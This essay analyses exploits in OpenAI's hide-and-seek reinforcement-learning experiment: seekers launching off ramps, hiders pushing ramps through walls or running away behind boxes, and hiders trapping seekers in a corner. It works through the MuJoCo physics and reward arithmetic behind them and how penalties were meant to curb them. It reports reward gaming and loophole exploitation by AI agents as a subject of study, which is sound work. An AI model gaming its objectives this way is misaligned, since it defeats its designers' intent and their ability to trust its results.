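Box surfing depends on a ramp that seekers can reach. Seekers also learned to launch themselves upward off ramps, and hiders learned to push ramps out of the arena. There is much less public evidence for these tricks than for box surfing, because OpenAI described each of them in a single caption.

Packt Hub reproduced both captions. According to the first, seekers learn that they can launch themselves upward by running at a wall with a ramp at the right angle. According to the second, hiders "abuse contact physics" and remove ramps from the play area. OpenAI also posted the first caption on Twitter on September 17, 2019, and Tech Monitor (2019) quoted the post. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker and colleagues don't mention either trick by name and write only that agents exploited inaccuracies in the physics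 simulation.

The claim that ramps went through walls comes from the press. Benson reports that agents pushed ramps through the outside walls at certain angles, and Engadget's *OpenAI experiment proves that even bots cheat at hide-and-seek* gives much the same account. Both articles quote Bowen Baker, so he may have supplied the detail, but neither attributes it to him. Hackaday's *Hide and Seek AI Shows Emergent Tool Use* (2021) describes the hiders throwing ramps out of the playfield, which could mean over a wall rather than through it.

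Only the hiders' caption refers to contact physics. Launching may also have relied on an error in contact physics, but a ramp can throw something into the air without one.

### What the seekers gained

Normally, the height of the ramp limits how tall a wall a seeker can cross. A launched seeker keeps rising after it leaves the ramp, so it could cross a taller wall, or look over one and fall back. According to Tech Monitor, launched agents get a bird's-eye view of their opponents.

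A launched seeker gains much more by landing in the hiders' fort than by briefly seeing a hider during the flight. At two points for each timestep with a hider in view, seeing one for five timesteps gains 10 points, while landing in the fort halfway through the main phase and keeping the hiders in view until the end gains 144. OpenAI did not report whether launched seekers usually landed inside forts or whether most flights gained them anything.

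Seekers might also have been able to launch from a locked ramp. Hiders locked ramps at the edge of the play area, and if an outer wall was nearby, a seeker could have run at the wall without moving the ramp. The seeker would have been far from the fort, so the launch could at most have let it see the hiders.

### What the hiders gained

A ramp outside the walls, unlike one locked at the edge of the play area, can't help seekers reach a fort or the top of a box. Hiders that removed both ramps would have prevented ordinary ramp use and box surfing without having to lock every spare box. To retrieve a ramp, a seeker would have had to get past the wall, risk the penalty for going too far outside, and find a way to bring the ramp back in.

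Hiders do better with fewer ramps. When OpenAI put trained agents in arenas with three or four ramps instead of two, the hiders' reward fell, though only gradually. Pushing a ramp through a wall might still have been a poor use of the preparation phase if getting the angle right took many attempts, since locking a ramp takes one action once it is in place.

The hiders cannot usually have removed both ramps late in the main experiment, because the surfing seekers climbed ramps that hiders had locked inside the arena. The hiders responded to the surfing by locking boxes. Either ramp removal was rare or unreliable in that experiment, or it happened mostly in another version of the environment.

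### How MuJoCo computes contact

OpenAI published no force measurements for either trick, so any explanation of the mechanics is only probable. The best guide is *Computation*, the chapter of the MuJoCo physics engine's manual that explains its mathematics. It describes the 2026 version. Some collision detection methods have changed since the version OpenAI used, but the features that matter here are basic to the engine's design.

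MuJoCo divides time into short physics steps. These need not match the 240 timesteps of an episode, since a simulation can run several physics steps for each action that an agent takes. In each physics step, MuJoCo does the following:

1. It works out the position of every body.
2. It finds the bodies that are touching or overlapping, and measures the depth of each overlap.
3. It calculates the contact forces, taking account of the other forces on the bodies.
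4. It updates the velocities and uses them to move the bodies to their next positions.

The engine searches for contacts using the bodies' positions at that moment. It does not trace the path a body took since the last step, so it can miss a collision that happens between steps.

MuJoCo also lets bodies overlap slightly. It records the distance between two surfaces as positive when they are apart, zero when they touch and negative when one has entered the other. It allows overlap because real materials deform under pressure, and because perfectly hard contact makes some useful calculations impossible. For example, if a robot pushes against a perfectly hard wall and nothing moves, the force can't be calculated from the motion alone. A designer can make contacts in MuJoCo stiff enough to look hard, but not perfectly hard.

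When two bodies overlap, the engine calculates a target acceleration that would separate them. If the overlap has depth *p* and the bodies are still closing at speed *u*, the target is:

*a*ₜ = *kp* + *bu*

The first term acts like a compressed spring and grows with the depth of the overlap. The second term, damping, resists the motion. The constants *k* and *b* set their respective strengths.

The engine does not simply impose this target. It combines it with the acceleration *a*₀ that the bodies would have if there were no contact between them, roughly as follows:

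*a* = *d* *a*ₜ + (1 − *d*) *a*₀

Here *d* is a number between 0 and 1 that MuJoCo calls the impedance. The contact is nearly hard when *d* is close to 1, and at lower values a body that pushes steadily against another sinks further into it.

The length of the physics step also matters, and according to the manual it is perhaps the most important setting a user can adjust. Shorter steps make the simulation more accurate and stable, but slower. OpenAI was simulating tens of billions of timesteps, so it had a strong reason not to make the steps shorter than necessary.

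### How a ramp could launch a seeker

Suppose a 1-meter-high ramp stands with its tall end against a wall and its slope at 45 degrees. A 1-kilogram seeker starts at the bottom and pushes itself toward the wall with a force of 20 newtons. Gravity is 10 m/s², and there is no friction. These numbers are illustrative. The seeker's push presses the ramp against the wall, so the ramp doesn't slide away.

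By the top of the slope, the seeker has moved 1 meter horizontally, so its push has done 20 joules of work. Lifting it by 1 meter has used 10 joules. The other 10 leave it moving along the slope at √20, or about 4.5 m/s, which is 3.2 m/s horizontally and 3.2 m/s upward. The wall stops the horizontal motion but not the upward motion. The seeker then rises by another 3.2² / (2 × 10), or about 0.5 meters, so it reaches a height of 1.5 meters from a 1-meter ramp without any error in the simulation.

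A ramp's slope is fixed unless the ramp tips over, so the "right angle" in OpenAI's caption probably refers to the direction the ramp faced. If the ramp stood at an angle to the wall, its slope and the wall could form a narrowing gap. A seeker that ran into the gap would press against both. The wall would push it only sideways, while the slope would also push it upward. The sideways pushes would largely cancel, so the seeker would move up.

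Soft contact could also add to the launch. If the seeker arrives at 3 m/s and each physics step lasts 0.02 seconds, it moves 6 centimeters per step, so it can be almost 6 centimeters inside the ramp before the engine detects the contact and applies any force. With a stiffness *k* of 2,500 per second squared, the spring term alone then gives a target acceleration of 2,500 × 0.06 = 150 m/s², or about 15 times gravity. On a 45-degree slope, about 106 m/s² of that is upward.

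A real spring stores the energy used to compress it. Here the seeker got into the ramp between two checks, so it met no resistance and did no work against the contact. The overlap still corresponds to a spring energy of ½*kp*², or 4.5 joules per kilogram. If the contact returned all of that energy as upward motion, the seeker would rise an extra 45 centimeters.

Damping exists partly to prevent this, and a well-damped contact would give back much less, but how well it works depends on the settings. In a passage about a new way of advancing the simulation, the manual explains that a contact can rebound on impact if its spring is too stiff for the length of the physics step, and describes a safeguard.

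In these examples, the launch without an error and the extra height from an overlap are about the same, at 50 and 45 centimeters. Knowing only that seekers flew upward is therefore not enough to tell which mechanism was responsible, and it could easily have been both.

### How a ramp could get through a wall

The simplest way for an object to pass through a wall is to be on one side at one physics step and on the other side at the next, which programmers call tunneling. A very small object moving at 6 m/s travels 12 centimeters in a physics step of 0.02 seconds. If it is 1 centimeter in front of a wall 10 centimeters thick at one step, it is 1 centimeter behind the wall at the next. The engine detects no contact at either position, so it applies no force. With a step of 0.005 seconds, the object would move only 3 centimeters at a time and would be inside the wall for at least three steps.

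To skip a wall completely, a ramp has to travel its own length plus the thickness of the wall in one time step. A 1-meter ramp would have to move 1.1 meters in 0.02 seconds to skip a 0.1-meter wall. That is 55 m/s, far faster than an agent is likely to run, so ramps probably did not pass through walls in a single step.

Steady pushing does not look much more promising if the contacts are stiff. An agent and a ramp with a combined mass of 5 kilograms, pushed with 20 newtons, would accelerate at 4 m/s² if the wall were not there. They come to rest against the wall when the two parts of the engine's compromise balance:

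*dkp* = (1 − *d*) × 4

With an impedance of 0.9 and a stiffness of 2,500, the ramp sinks only 0.2 millimeters into the wall. With much softer settings, an impedance of 0.5 and a stiffness of 100, it sinks 4 centimeters. Three hiders pushing together could get a corner of the ramp through a 10-centimeter wall, but the rest would still be in the arena.

Turning the ramp is more likely to work, because a grabbed object turns with the agent. If a hider holds one end of a 2-meter ramp and spins at 10 radians per second (about one and a half turns per second), the far end moves at 20 m/s. It covers about 40 centimeters in a 0.02-second step, which is enough to carry a corner across the wall before the engine applies any force to the ramp.

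The ramp now straddles the wall, and the engine has to push it out to one side or the other. Methods for resolving collisions commonly choose the direction that needs the least movement. If the ramp measures 1 meter along its direction of travel and the wall is 10 centimeters thick, the shorter way out leads outside once more than 55 centimeters of the ramp has passed the wall's inner face. From then on, the force that should keep the ramp in the arena helps push it out. If the ramp meets the wall along a shorter dimension, it doesn't have to go as far before the force changes direction.

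This would explain the "certain angles" in the press reports, since a ramp pushed flat against the wall would stay there. But the spin rate, wall and ramp in this example are invented, and a ramp could pass through a wall in other ways. For instance, a ramp jammed between a wall and a locked box could overlap both, and the correction for its overlap with the box could push it into the wall.

### The same errors in simulated evolution

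Baker and colleagues place their experiment in a tradition going back to Karl Sims, who evolved creatures in a simulated three-dimensional world in 1994. When they call for environments without unwanted behaviors, they cite *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, a 2018 collection of anecdotes by Joel Lehman, Jeff Clune and many other researchers. Two of its stories about Sims's creatures closely resemble the ramp tricks.

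Sims's simulator used a simple method for updating motion that was accurate enough at ordinary speeds but accumulated errors when something moved very fast. Some creatures that had to swim evolved to twitch small body parts rapidly, and the errors drove them through the water at impossible speeds. Some that had to jump evolved to knock the corners of two body parts together in a particular way, which set off an error in the collision code that threw them into the air.

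In the jumping case, and apparently with the ramps, the error appeared only with an unusual kind of contact and angle. A designer who tests a simulator by dropping boxes and walking agents into walls can easily miss such an error. Evolution and reinforcement learning can find it because they try enormous numbers of movements and keep those that score well. A movement that uses the error to gain energy or push an object through a wall can score very well.

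Sims scored his creatures on swimming and jumping, so any free energy from a simulation error helped them immediately. But seekers get no reward for height, so launching became useful only once there were hiders behind walls. Throwing a ramp away became useful only once seekers had learned to climb ramps. Both flaws could have been in the environment from the first episode without affecting any agent's score.

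### Dates, versions and repairs

OpenAI has not reported when either trick first appeared, and press accounts differ on the order. Hackaday puts ramp removal before box surfing, where Baker and colleagues put ramp defense, so it may have merged the two. Engadget puts ramp removal after ramp defense, but it dates ramp defense to about 85 million games rather than 110 million, apparently because it left out the first 25 million, so its chronology is weak evidence. Tech Monitor lists both tricks among the results of the agents that OpenAI rewarded for novelty. This looks like a mistake, because those agents had no opponents to spy on or deprive of ramps.

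It is also unclear how many training runs produced the tricks. OpenAI's statistics for its three main runs include the greatest distance that any ramp moved, but a ramp pushed through a wall and one dragged to the edge would both count as long movements. Baker and colleagues note that such figures do not show direction. The number of locked ramps might help a little, since hiders had no need to lock a ramp they had already thrown out, but a low number could equally mean that the hiders had run out of time.

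It is also unclear which version of the environment produced these behaviors. OpenAI introduced them as lessons learned on the way to its main result, which suggests that at least some came from earlier versions. Even in the main experiment, the presence and position of the outer walls varied from game to game. Where a wall was missing, hiders could have dragged a ramp out of the play area without any contact error, so a count of ramps that ended up outside could include some that never went through a wall.

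Baker told Benson that box surfing was probably the team's biggest surprise, but neither Benson's article nor Engadget's quotes him on when the ramp tricks appeared or how OpenAI dealt with them.

No fix is documented for either trick. Thicker walls would have made it harder to push ramps through. Shorter physics steps would have reduced the overlaps behind both exploits but slowed training. Stiffer contacts would have resisted a steady push but could have made rebounds worse unless the steps were also shortened. MuJoCo resets a simulation when positions or velocities become invalid or extremely large, but this would not have helped, because a ramp resting outside a wall has ordinary values.

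The instructions for the released code, *Environment generation code for Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, don't mention either trick or any fix. According to the instructions, one file produces the main version of hide-and-seek, a version with food, and the simpler quadrant version with a single ramp. Even if the settings in that file prevented both exploits, OpenAI might have chosen those settings for another reason.

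In the quadrant version, however, both teams lost points for taking an object outside, which would have discouraged hiders from removing the ramp. They had more reason to remove it in this version because they could not lock it. Baker and colleagues do not say whether they added the penalty because hiders had been throwing ramps out.

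## Running out of the play area and the penalties against it

Without an explicit penalty for leaving the play area, hiders in rare cases learn to take a box and run with it endlessly, according to OpenAI's video caption, which Packt Hub reproduced. *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* adds that they used the boxes as shields.

Dharna and colleagues write that the arena had no boundary in early builds. In their account, hiders used their head start to grab a wall and run backward with it forever, and they always won. Walls in the published game cannot move, so this "wall" was probably an elongated box. "Always" and "in rare cases" could both be right if few hiders learned to run away but those that did never lost.

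### Why the reward favors running

The visibility reward depends on whether a seeker sees a hider, not on where the hider is. A lone hider behind a box 100 meters from the arena earns the same +1 per timestep as one inside a fort, for a total of 144 points if no seeker sees it all game.

Running also takes less building than making a fort, because a runner needs one box on the side facing the seekers, while a fort has to block the view from every side. The movement force can push a hider in any horizontal direction, whichever way it faces, so the hider can face the seekers, hold the box in front of itself and back away.

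A single box shields a hider better the farther the hider gets from the seekers. If we treat the hider as a point 1 meter behind a flat shield 1 meter wide, the shield covers an angle of about 53 degrees. Two seekers 8 meters apart and 5 meters in front of the hider are about 77 degrees apart from its position, so the shield cannot block both. At 20 meters, that angle shrinks to about 23 degrees, and the same shield can hide the hider from both.

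A seeker without a box to carry is probably faster, but the hider has a head start of 96 timesteps. If both start from the same spot and run at constant speeds, the hider can run for 240 timesteps and the seeker for 144. The seeker therefore has to be at least two-thirds faster to catch up before the game ends. A seeker that runs twice as fast catches up 96 timesteps into the main phase. Even if it then sees the hider at every remaining timestep, the hider finishes with 96 − 48 = +48 points. The seeker also has to get around the box, and the hider can turn to keep the box between them.

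Running is still no better than a good fort, which also earns 144 points, and this may be why running was rare. The team reward gave larger teams another reason to prefer forts, since one fort can hold three hiders but three runners may need three shields.

### Moving shields

OpenAI's tests with less varied arenas fit this explanation. In arenas without walls, where forts take the most work to build, lone hiders ran away and used boxes as moving shields, while larger teams still built forts.

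Moving shields did not appear in every test with a lone hider and no walls. Baker and colleagues do not report them for the most uniform setting, which also fixed the starting positions. A hider could perhaps memorize one building routine when everything starts in the same place each game, though the paper gives no explanation.

A hider can use a moving shield without leaving the play area. Baker and colleagues do not say whether hiders in these tests did leave, or whether the penalty for leaving applied. If it did, hiders could have avoided it by backing away from the seekers in circles inside the area, since the penalty depends only on position.

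The tests also suggest why OpenAI would want to stop even rare escapes. If hiders run instead of building forts, ramps don't help the seekers reach them, and the later stages, which depend on forts, can't develop.

### A penalty of 10 points

Under OpenAI's published rule, an agent on either team receives a reward of −10 for going too far outside the play area, which the paper defines as leaving an 18-meter square. According to Dharna and colleagues, the developers also added walls around the arena, and the penalty was "presumably" a backup in case agents got past them.

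The penalty was probably more than a backup to outer walls. Some arenas in the main experiment may not have had them, and there the penalty may have been the only thing that discouraged hiders from leaving. In its caption, OpenAI also gives the lack of a penalty, not the lack of walls, as the condition for endless running.

The penalty's strength as a deterrent depends on how often OpenAI applied it. If it applied the 10-point penalty only once, a hider that left the play area and stayed out of sight for all 144 scoring timesteps would still finish with 144 − 10 = +134. Even with OpenAI's discount factor of 0.998 per timestep, those 144 points are worth about 103 at the start of the episode, roughly ten times the penalty.

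A one-time penalty could still stop endless running, depending on how well the hider would score by staying. A perfect fort earns 144 points, 10 more than running. But a hider loses two points for each timestep in view compared with staying hidden, so running is better than a fort that leaves the hiders exposed for more than five timesteps. If every break-in happens 60 timesteps into the main phase, each one leaves the hiders with −24 points apiece. The fort's average score is then 144 − 168*p*, where *p* is the chance of a break-in, and running scores higher on average once *p* exceeds about 6%. A one-time penalty would therefore work best while forts were secure and become too weak as seekers learned to use ramps.

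The penalty would also deter a seeker from following a hider outside, because the seeker would lose 10 points too and would need to see the hider for more than five timesteps to make up the loss.

If OpenAI instead applied the penalty at every timestep outside, a hider would net 1 − 10 = −9 points for each hidden timestep there, while the worst possible timestep inside loses only 1. A brief trip outside could still raise its score, but for each timestep outside, the trip would have to turn more than five others from seen to hidden. Visibility can change a hider's score by at most 288 points, so a trip of 29 or more scoring timesteps could never raise it.

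Baker and colleagues do not say whether agents are penalized at every timestep they spend outside the play area. Their wording slightly favors that reading, because they describe the visibility reward in the same way, as "a reward of 1 if all hiders are hidden", and agents receive that reward at every timestep. Someone running OpenAI's released code could check by placing an agent outside the square and printing its reward, but the result would not necessarily apply to the main experiment.

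It is equally unclear whether the penalty applied during the preparation phase. Both the paper and OpenAI's post state that all agents receive zero reward in that phase, which taken literally cancels the penalty too. This matters because hiders can use their head start to leave the arena before the main phase begins. For a hider that leaves 40 timesteps before the main phase, never returns and is never in view, the possible totals are:

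| Penalty | Applies during preparation | Does not apply during preparation |
|---|---|---|
| Once, on crossing the boundary | +134 | +144 |
| At every timestep outside | −1,696 | −1,296 |

In the upper right case, the penalty would fix nothing, because the hider could cross the boundary without ever being penalized. A repeated penalty works either way, because it starts by the time the hider starts scoring.

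Dharna and colleagues describe another rule, in which the penalty grew with the distance an agent went outside. They may be describing an earlier build. OpenAI's own paper, which is better evidence for the published experiment, gives a flat penalty of −10. With a distance-based penalty, each step back toward the arena would reduce the penalty, whereas with a flat one, an agent far outside gets no immediate benefit from turning around.

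### Removing the benefit instead

Dharna and colleagues describe a similar exploit in StarCraft II, a strategy game in which researchers were training agents to control small armies. Rewards were rising, but when the researchers watched the games, they found that the agents had learned to run out of the area where the training software controlled them. StarCraft's built-in computer player then took over and fought the battle competently. The researchers changed the boundary logic so that the built-in player could no longer take over.

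That repair removed the benefit of leaving without adding a penalty. A comparable change to hide-and-seek would count any hider outside the square as seen. The hider would lose the usual point for every scoring timestep outside and gain nothing by running there. OpenAI would not have had to choose the size of a separate penalty, although hiders might still have left briefly to get around a seeker.

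The reward would have been a poor way to detect escapes in hide-and-seek too, because a hider that escapes and one that builds a perfect fort both score 144 before any penalty.

### Boundaries in the other versions

In the main version, the published penalty applies only to agents that leave the play area. The quadrant version also penalized agents for taking objects outside, but Baker and colleagues do not give the amount. *AutoDIME*, whose first author, Ingmar Kanitscheider, also worked on the hide-and-seek paper, uses a slightly modified quadrant arena and gives the penalty as −10 for leaving or for bringing an object out. Neither paper connects the rule to ramp removal.

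Even a single 10-point penalty could be enough to stop hiders from throwing the ramp out, because they could pull it into their room without being penalized. Throwing it out would have to keep them hidden for more than five extra timesteps to outweigh the penalty.

In another version, OpenAI gave hiders a reason to stay near the center. It placed five food pellets there, each worth up to +1 per timestep to every hider, but only while all the hiders were out of sight and the food was close and visible to them. A team that built its fort around the food could earn up to 6 points per timestep, compared with 1 for a team that hid elsewhere. Over a whole main phase, the maximum totals would be 864 and 144 points. Hiders learned to build forts around the food.

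This kind of incentive can fail when the area to protect is too large. In a variant with no outer walls, the food disappeared when a hider came close and reappeared elsewhere in a central square, so hiders needed a fort large enough to cover the whole square. When the square's sides were a sixth as long as the arena's, hiders learned to build one in about 15 billion samples of experience. At a fifth, they needed 45 billion, and at a quarter, they ignored the food and built a small fort for themselves. Baker and colleagues do not report endless running in this variant. The usual penalty for leaving the play area may be part of the reason, since the variant kept the reward structure of the other food version.

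### The food protection game

OpenAI's clearest evidence on how a boundary penalty affects learning comes from a game with no reward for hiding or seeking. Three hiders had to protect 50 food pellets from two seekers in a walled arena with seven elongated boxes. The pellets were scattered at random in a central square with sides two-thirds as long as the arena's. Each time a seeker collected a pellet, every seeker gained 3 points, every hider lost 3 points, and the pellet disappeared for good.

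An episode lasted 200 timesteps. Only the hiders could move during the first 100, both teams could move during the next 40, and only the seekers could move during the last 60, so the hiders had to build a defense that would hold after they could no longer move. After the preparation phase, hiders received a penalty of −1 for being too close to the arena wall. OpenAI added this penalty to keep them within the food region.

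Baker and colleagues expected the hiders to build a large fort around as much of the food as possible, and they call what happened instead "completely surprising". During the preparation phase, the hiders searched for the immobilized seekers, pushed them into a corner, and boxed them in. Two hiders did the pushing. The third followed at a distance, then quickly fetched a box and placed it where it would not block the others' way out. The hiders used two elongated boxes to close the trap securely.

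Trapping the seekers in a corner takes fewer boxes than enclosing the whole food region. The food region's perimeter is 8/3 times the width of the arena, so each of seven boxes would need to be about 38% as long as the arena is wide. In a corner, the arena provides two sides of the trap and the hiders need only two boxes for the rest. A trap that holds both seekers also protects all 50 pellets, worth 150 points to each hider, wherever the pellets are. Seekers could not move on their own during the preparation phase, but hiders could evidently still move them.

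OpenAI then varied the penalty for being near the wall:

| When the penalty applied | Samples before the trap emerged | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 35 billion | One hider stayed in the trap with the seekers |
| After preparation | 70 billion | The hiders got out after closing the trap |
| Throughout the episode | 140 billion | The hiders stayed near the center and pushed the seekers with an elongated box |

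Each extension of the penalty doubled the experience the hiders needed, but none prevented the trap. If a sample is one timestep of the game, the totals correspond to 175 million, 350 million and 700 million episodes. Baker and colleagues give only one approximate figure for each setting and do not report how much repeated runs varied, so the exact doubling may be partly chance.

Under the penalties, the hiders obeyed the boundary but still behaved in ways the researchers had not expected. When the penalty started after preparation, the hiders could approach the wall while they set the trap and only had to get away afterward. When it applied throughout, it discouraged them from pushing a seeker all the way into a corner by hand, and they used a long box to reach the corner from farther away.

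Running out of the hide-and-seek arena was easier to deter with a penalty than trapping seekers in a corner. A hider has to be outside to run away forever, so a large enough penalty for being outside outweighs any reward from the strategy. A hider can trap seekers without staying near the wall, so the penalty in that case only made the easiest method less rewarding.

OpenAI could have prevented the corner trap directly by fixing the seekers in place during preparation, but the hiders might then have built a trap around each seeker where it stood. In the open, that could take four boxes per seeker, or eight in all, and the hiders had only seven. Seven could have been enough if the two seekers started close together or near a wall.

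## Why some exploits were called strategies and others bugs

Baker and colleagues call trapping seekers in a corner a strategy, even though OpenAI did not expect hiders to do it. They also call box surfing a strategy, the fifth of six in their main experiment. But in the paper's closing discussion, they list surfing as one way agents exploited "small inaccuracies" in the environment's design, along with hiders running away behind boxes and agents using errors in the physics simulation. They then call for research on environments without such "unwanted behaviors".

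Surfing can be both a strategy and an unwanted behavior. A strategy is something an agent does to win, and it can rely on a bug, which is a fault in the environment. This doesn't explain why OpenAI counted surfing among the six strategies but left out the other three exploits.

OpenAI's post on the experiment doesn't settle the question either. In it, OpenAI writes that it had not known its environment supported some of the six strategies. Later, under the heading "Surprising behaviors", it discusses agents that exploit an environment or physics engine in unintended ways. The four captions from that part, which Packt Hub reproduced, list surfing with endless running and the two ramp tricks. Their wording differs slightly, since both ramp tricks are labeled "ramp exploitation" and the hiders "abuse" contact physics, while surfing and endless running have neutral names. If OpenAI meant anything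 by this difference, it was grouping endless running with surfing.

In a Twitter post reproduced by the technology site The Sociable, OpenAI combined strategies and exploits in one sentence. It wrote that the agents develop six strategies and counterstrategies, "ultimately using tools in the environment to break our simulated physics". If the quoted phrase refers to box surfing, it conflicts with OpenAI's explanation, which involves no error in the physics engine. If it refers to the ramp tricks, OpenAI presented them as the culmination of the six strategies, although they were not among the six.

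Journalists drew a sharper distinction. Benson describes surfing as part of the contest, then discusses "glitches", with ramp removal as the example. Engadget also calls ramp removal a glitch and leaves surfing out. Neither article quotes Bowen Baker using the word "glitch". Other writers sorted the tricks differently. The World Economic Forum's reprint describes surfing as exploiting an unintended feature of the game world, but still presents it as part of the arms race. *Ready or Not*, a summary from DeepLearning.AI, describes the agents as "hacking the game world's physics" after a series of increasingly clever strategies. Doyle (2019), in *AI plays hide-and-seek, finds new strategies along the way*, calls surfing "genius" and half-seriously considers calling ramp removal genius too.

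### What Baker told reporters

Baker told Quanta Magazine that the team had not expected box surfing to happen, "but it was exciting when it did." Quanta reported that the researchers took such behaviors as proof that their system could discover tasks no one expected in a setting with real-world rules. Box surfing is a poor example of discovery under real-world rules because it depends on an unrealistic movement rule.

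Baker's view of the ramp glitches is less clear. Engadget describes ramp removal and then reports that "this" suggested to Baker that AI might find solutions people would not think of. Benson quotes him making nearly the same point about putting agents in a much more complex world, with no mention of glitches. Baker may have been talking about the whole experiment, and Engadget may have added the link to ramps.

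In an IEEE Spectrum interview summarized by Doyle, Baker said unexpected behavior could become a safety problem in more complex environments. That concern looks well founded now that Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) describes agents improvising in ways their researchers never envisioned. Baker also found a "hopeful takeaway" in the chance that AI would solve problems whose solutions people can't imagine, but neither the concern nor the hope distinguishes box surfing from the ramp exploits.

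### Possible grounds for the distinction

OpenAI never published a rule for telling a strategy from a bug. The five grounds below are reconstructions, though some are close to what the team said.

Whether the researchers foresaw a behavior does not seem to have decided whether they called it a strategy or a bug. According to Quanta Magazine, they had predicted hiding, chasing and fort building, and Doyle writes that they expected all of the first four stages. Surfing and the corner trap surprised them, but they called both strategies. OpenAI said what had surprised it, but never said that a surprising behavior could not count as a strategy.

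It would also be odd to count only foreseen behaviors as strategies in this experiment, because OpenAI wanted to know whether competing agents would set each other tasks that nobody had designed. That rule would exclude the most interesting result the experiment could produce.

Under a weaker version of the test, an exploit counts as a strategy if the designers knew about the mechanics it combines. The corner trap passes fairly easily, because it combines pushing with boxes that block the way. Surfing fails, because the designers did not realize that an agent could move a box while standing on it. This result fits the paper's discussion section, which describes surfing as an inaccuracy, but conflicts with the list of six strategies, which includes surfing.

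If realism is the criterion, a behavior is a strategy if it could happen in the real world. The team came close to stating this criterion when it called its results "physically grounded" and the exploits "inaccuracies", which implies that the simulation was meant to match something. But this criterion nearly reverses OpenAI's list, because endless running would be a strategy and box surfing would not. A child playing hide-and-seek can leave the garden holding up a cardboard box as a shield, but can't ride the box across the lawn by leaning forward.

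It is also unclear how strict a test of realism should be. A hider can instantly fix a heavy box to the floor, without tools, so firmly that no seeker can drag it away. Forts depend on this. A strict enough test would rule out fort building and the later stages that depend on it.

Another possible distinction is that opponents can counter a strategy but not a bug. This explanation has better support in the OpenAI team's own statements. According to the abstract of *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, each of the six phases creates a new pressure for the opposing team to adapt, and Baker told Engadget much the same. Surfing qualifies as a strategy because hiders can lock the boxes. Ramp removal looks much worse for the seekers, who can't move while the hiders get rid of the ramps and can't climb anything afterward.

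An exploit that seems to have no answer may just not have been answered yet. Ramp defense looked unanswerable for about 270 million episodes. If OpenAI had stopped training midway through that period, ramp defense would have counted as a bug by this standard. Surf defense would still count as one, because nobody has reported an answer to it apart from catching hiders who run out of time.

An exploit could be called a strategy if it leads the other team to learn a new behavior. Hiders responded to box surfing by learning to lock boxes they had no other use for. A fast seeker might catch a hider that runs out of the arena, but it would do so by chasing, which seekers learned in the first stage, so the contest would return to where it started. OpenAI comes close to stating this criterion when it writes that each new strategy creates a previously nonexistent pressure to progress to the next stage.

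The last strategy in any run fails the test of leading to something new, because nothing follows it. More fundamentally, the test shows how useful a behavior was for an experiment on autocurricula, not whether the environment was working properly. Researchers who wanted agents to learn realistic ways of moving boxes would have considered surfing a fault no matter how many countermeasures it led to.

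OpenAI openly valued resemblance to human tool use. It preferred competition to novelty rewards partly because the competing agents' behavior was "far more human interpretable", and it gave shelter construction as an example. Danny Lange, vice president of AI at the game company Unity Technologies, told Quanta Magazine that a computer was now replicating behavior seen in living beings. That seems fair for forts and ramps, but box surfing resembles such behavior mostly in its name, which makes it easy to forget that no living being can surf this way.

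Resemblance to human behavior also excludes very little, because a suitable comparison can make any exploit look human. People under siege push away the attackers' ladders, which is roughly what ramp removal achieves. They carry shields when they run, and skateboarders launch themselves off ramps. Igor Mordatch, who worked on the project, told the magazine that the behavior seemed humanlike but that it was unclear whether the agents' knowledge was organized in a humanlike way.

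### How the behaviors compare

The table applies these grounds to the four exploits, ordinary ramp use and the trapping of seekers. OpenAI's statements support the entries on surprise and on what it called each behavior. The entries on realism and human resemblance are judgments, and so are the entries on possible counters where OpenAI observed none.

| Behavior | Did OpenAI foresee it? | Could it happen in the real world? | Could the other team answer it? | Did it lead to new behavior? | Does it resemble human tool use? | What OpenAI called it |
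|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ramp use | It caused no surprise | Yes | Yes, by locking ramps far away | Yes, ramp defense | Yes | Strategy |
| Box surfing | No | Not by a walking creature | Yes, by locking boxes | Yes, surf defense | Only in appearance | Strategy and unwanted behavior |
| Ramp launching | Apparently not | Perhaps, for modest heights | Probably, by keeping ramps from seekers | None reported | Somewhat | Surprising behavior |
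| Ramp removal | Apparently not | Not through a solid wall | Hardly, once the ramps are gone | None reported | In its purpose | Surprising behavior |
| Endless running | Apparently not | Yes | Perhaps, if seekers are fast enough | None reported | Yes, as a shield | Surprising and unwanted behavior |
| Trapping seekers | No | Yes | Not while seekers are immobilized | None reported from the seekers | Yes | Strategy |

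Baker and colleagues probably had the ramp tricks in mind when they mentioned errors in the physics simulation. If so, the tricks also fall under "unwanted behaviors".

OpenAI's labels best match whether a behavior drew a new response. Ramp use and surfing both did, and both are on OpenAI's list of six strategies. Nobody reported a new response to endless running or to either ramp trick, and none of these are on the list. The corner trap is an exception, since OpenAI called it a strategy without reporting any response from the seekers. But it comes from a separate game in which OpenAI was not counting stages, so "strategy" may just have been the natural word for how the hiders won. Surf defense is harder to explain, because it is on the list even though no new behavior followed it. The criterion could include surf defense if a behavior qualified either as a new response or as the cause of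 one. But ramp removal might then qualify too, as a response to ramp use, even though it is not on the list.

The match may also be partly circular, because OpenAI penalized agents for leaving the play area, which gave seekers little chance to develop an answer to endless running. Without the penalty, they might have learned to cut off a hider's escape or to take the boxes away first. The lack of a response is therefore weak evidence that none was possible.

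A more mundane explanation, which may well account for most of the distinction, is that the six strategies were the common ones. OpenAI wrote in a caption that endless running appeared only "in rare cases", and a behavior that a few agents show occasionally does not create a stage in the training statistics. OpenAI did not report how common surfing was either, but the hiders would hardly have learned to use scarce preparation time on boxes they did not need unless they were losing points to surfers fairly often. If the ramp tricks were rarer than that, OpenAI could have left them out of its count without having any view about what makes a strategy legitimate.

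### Penalize it, repair the world or leave it to the opponents

Designers who discover an exploit can penalize it, which leaves the behavior possible but makes it not worth doing. They can also change the simulated world so that the exploit no longer works, or leave it alone and see whether the other team finds a way to counter it.

Thicker walls or a stricter grab would change what agents can physically do, while a boundary penalty would leave the physics unchanged. A penalty is often the easiest of these to try because the designer does not have to work out what else a change in the physics might break.

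The documented response to **endless running** is a penalty for leaving the play area, which OpenAI says is meant to confine agents to "a reasonable space". The outer walls that Dharna and colleagues describe would also be a change to the world, but OpenAI's own account does not connect any walls with endless running.

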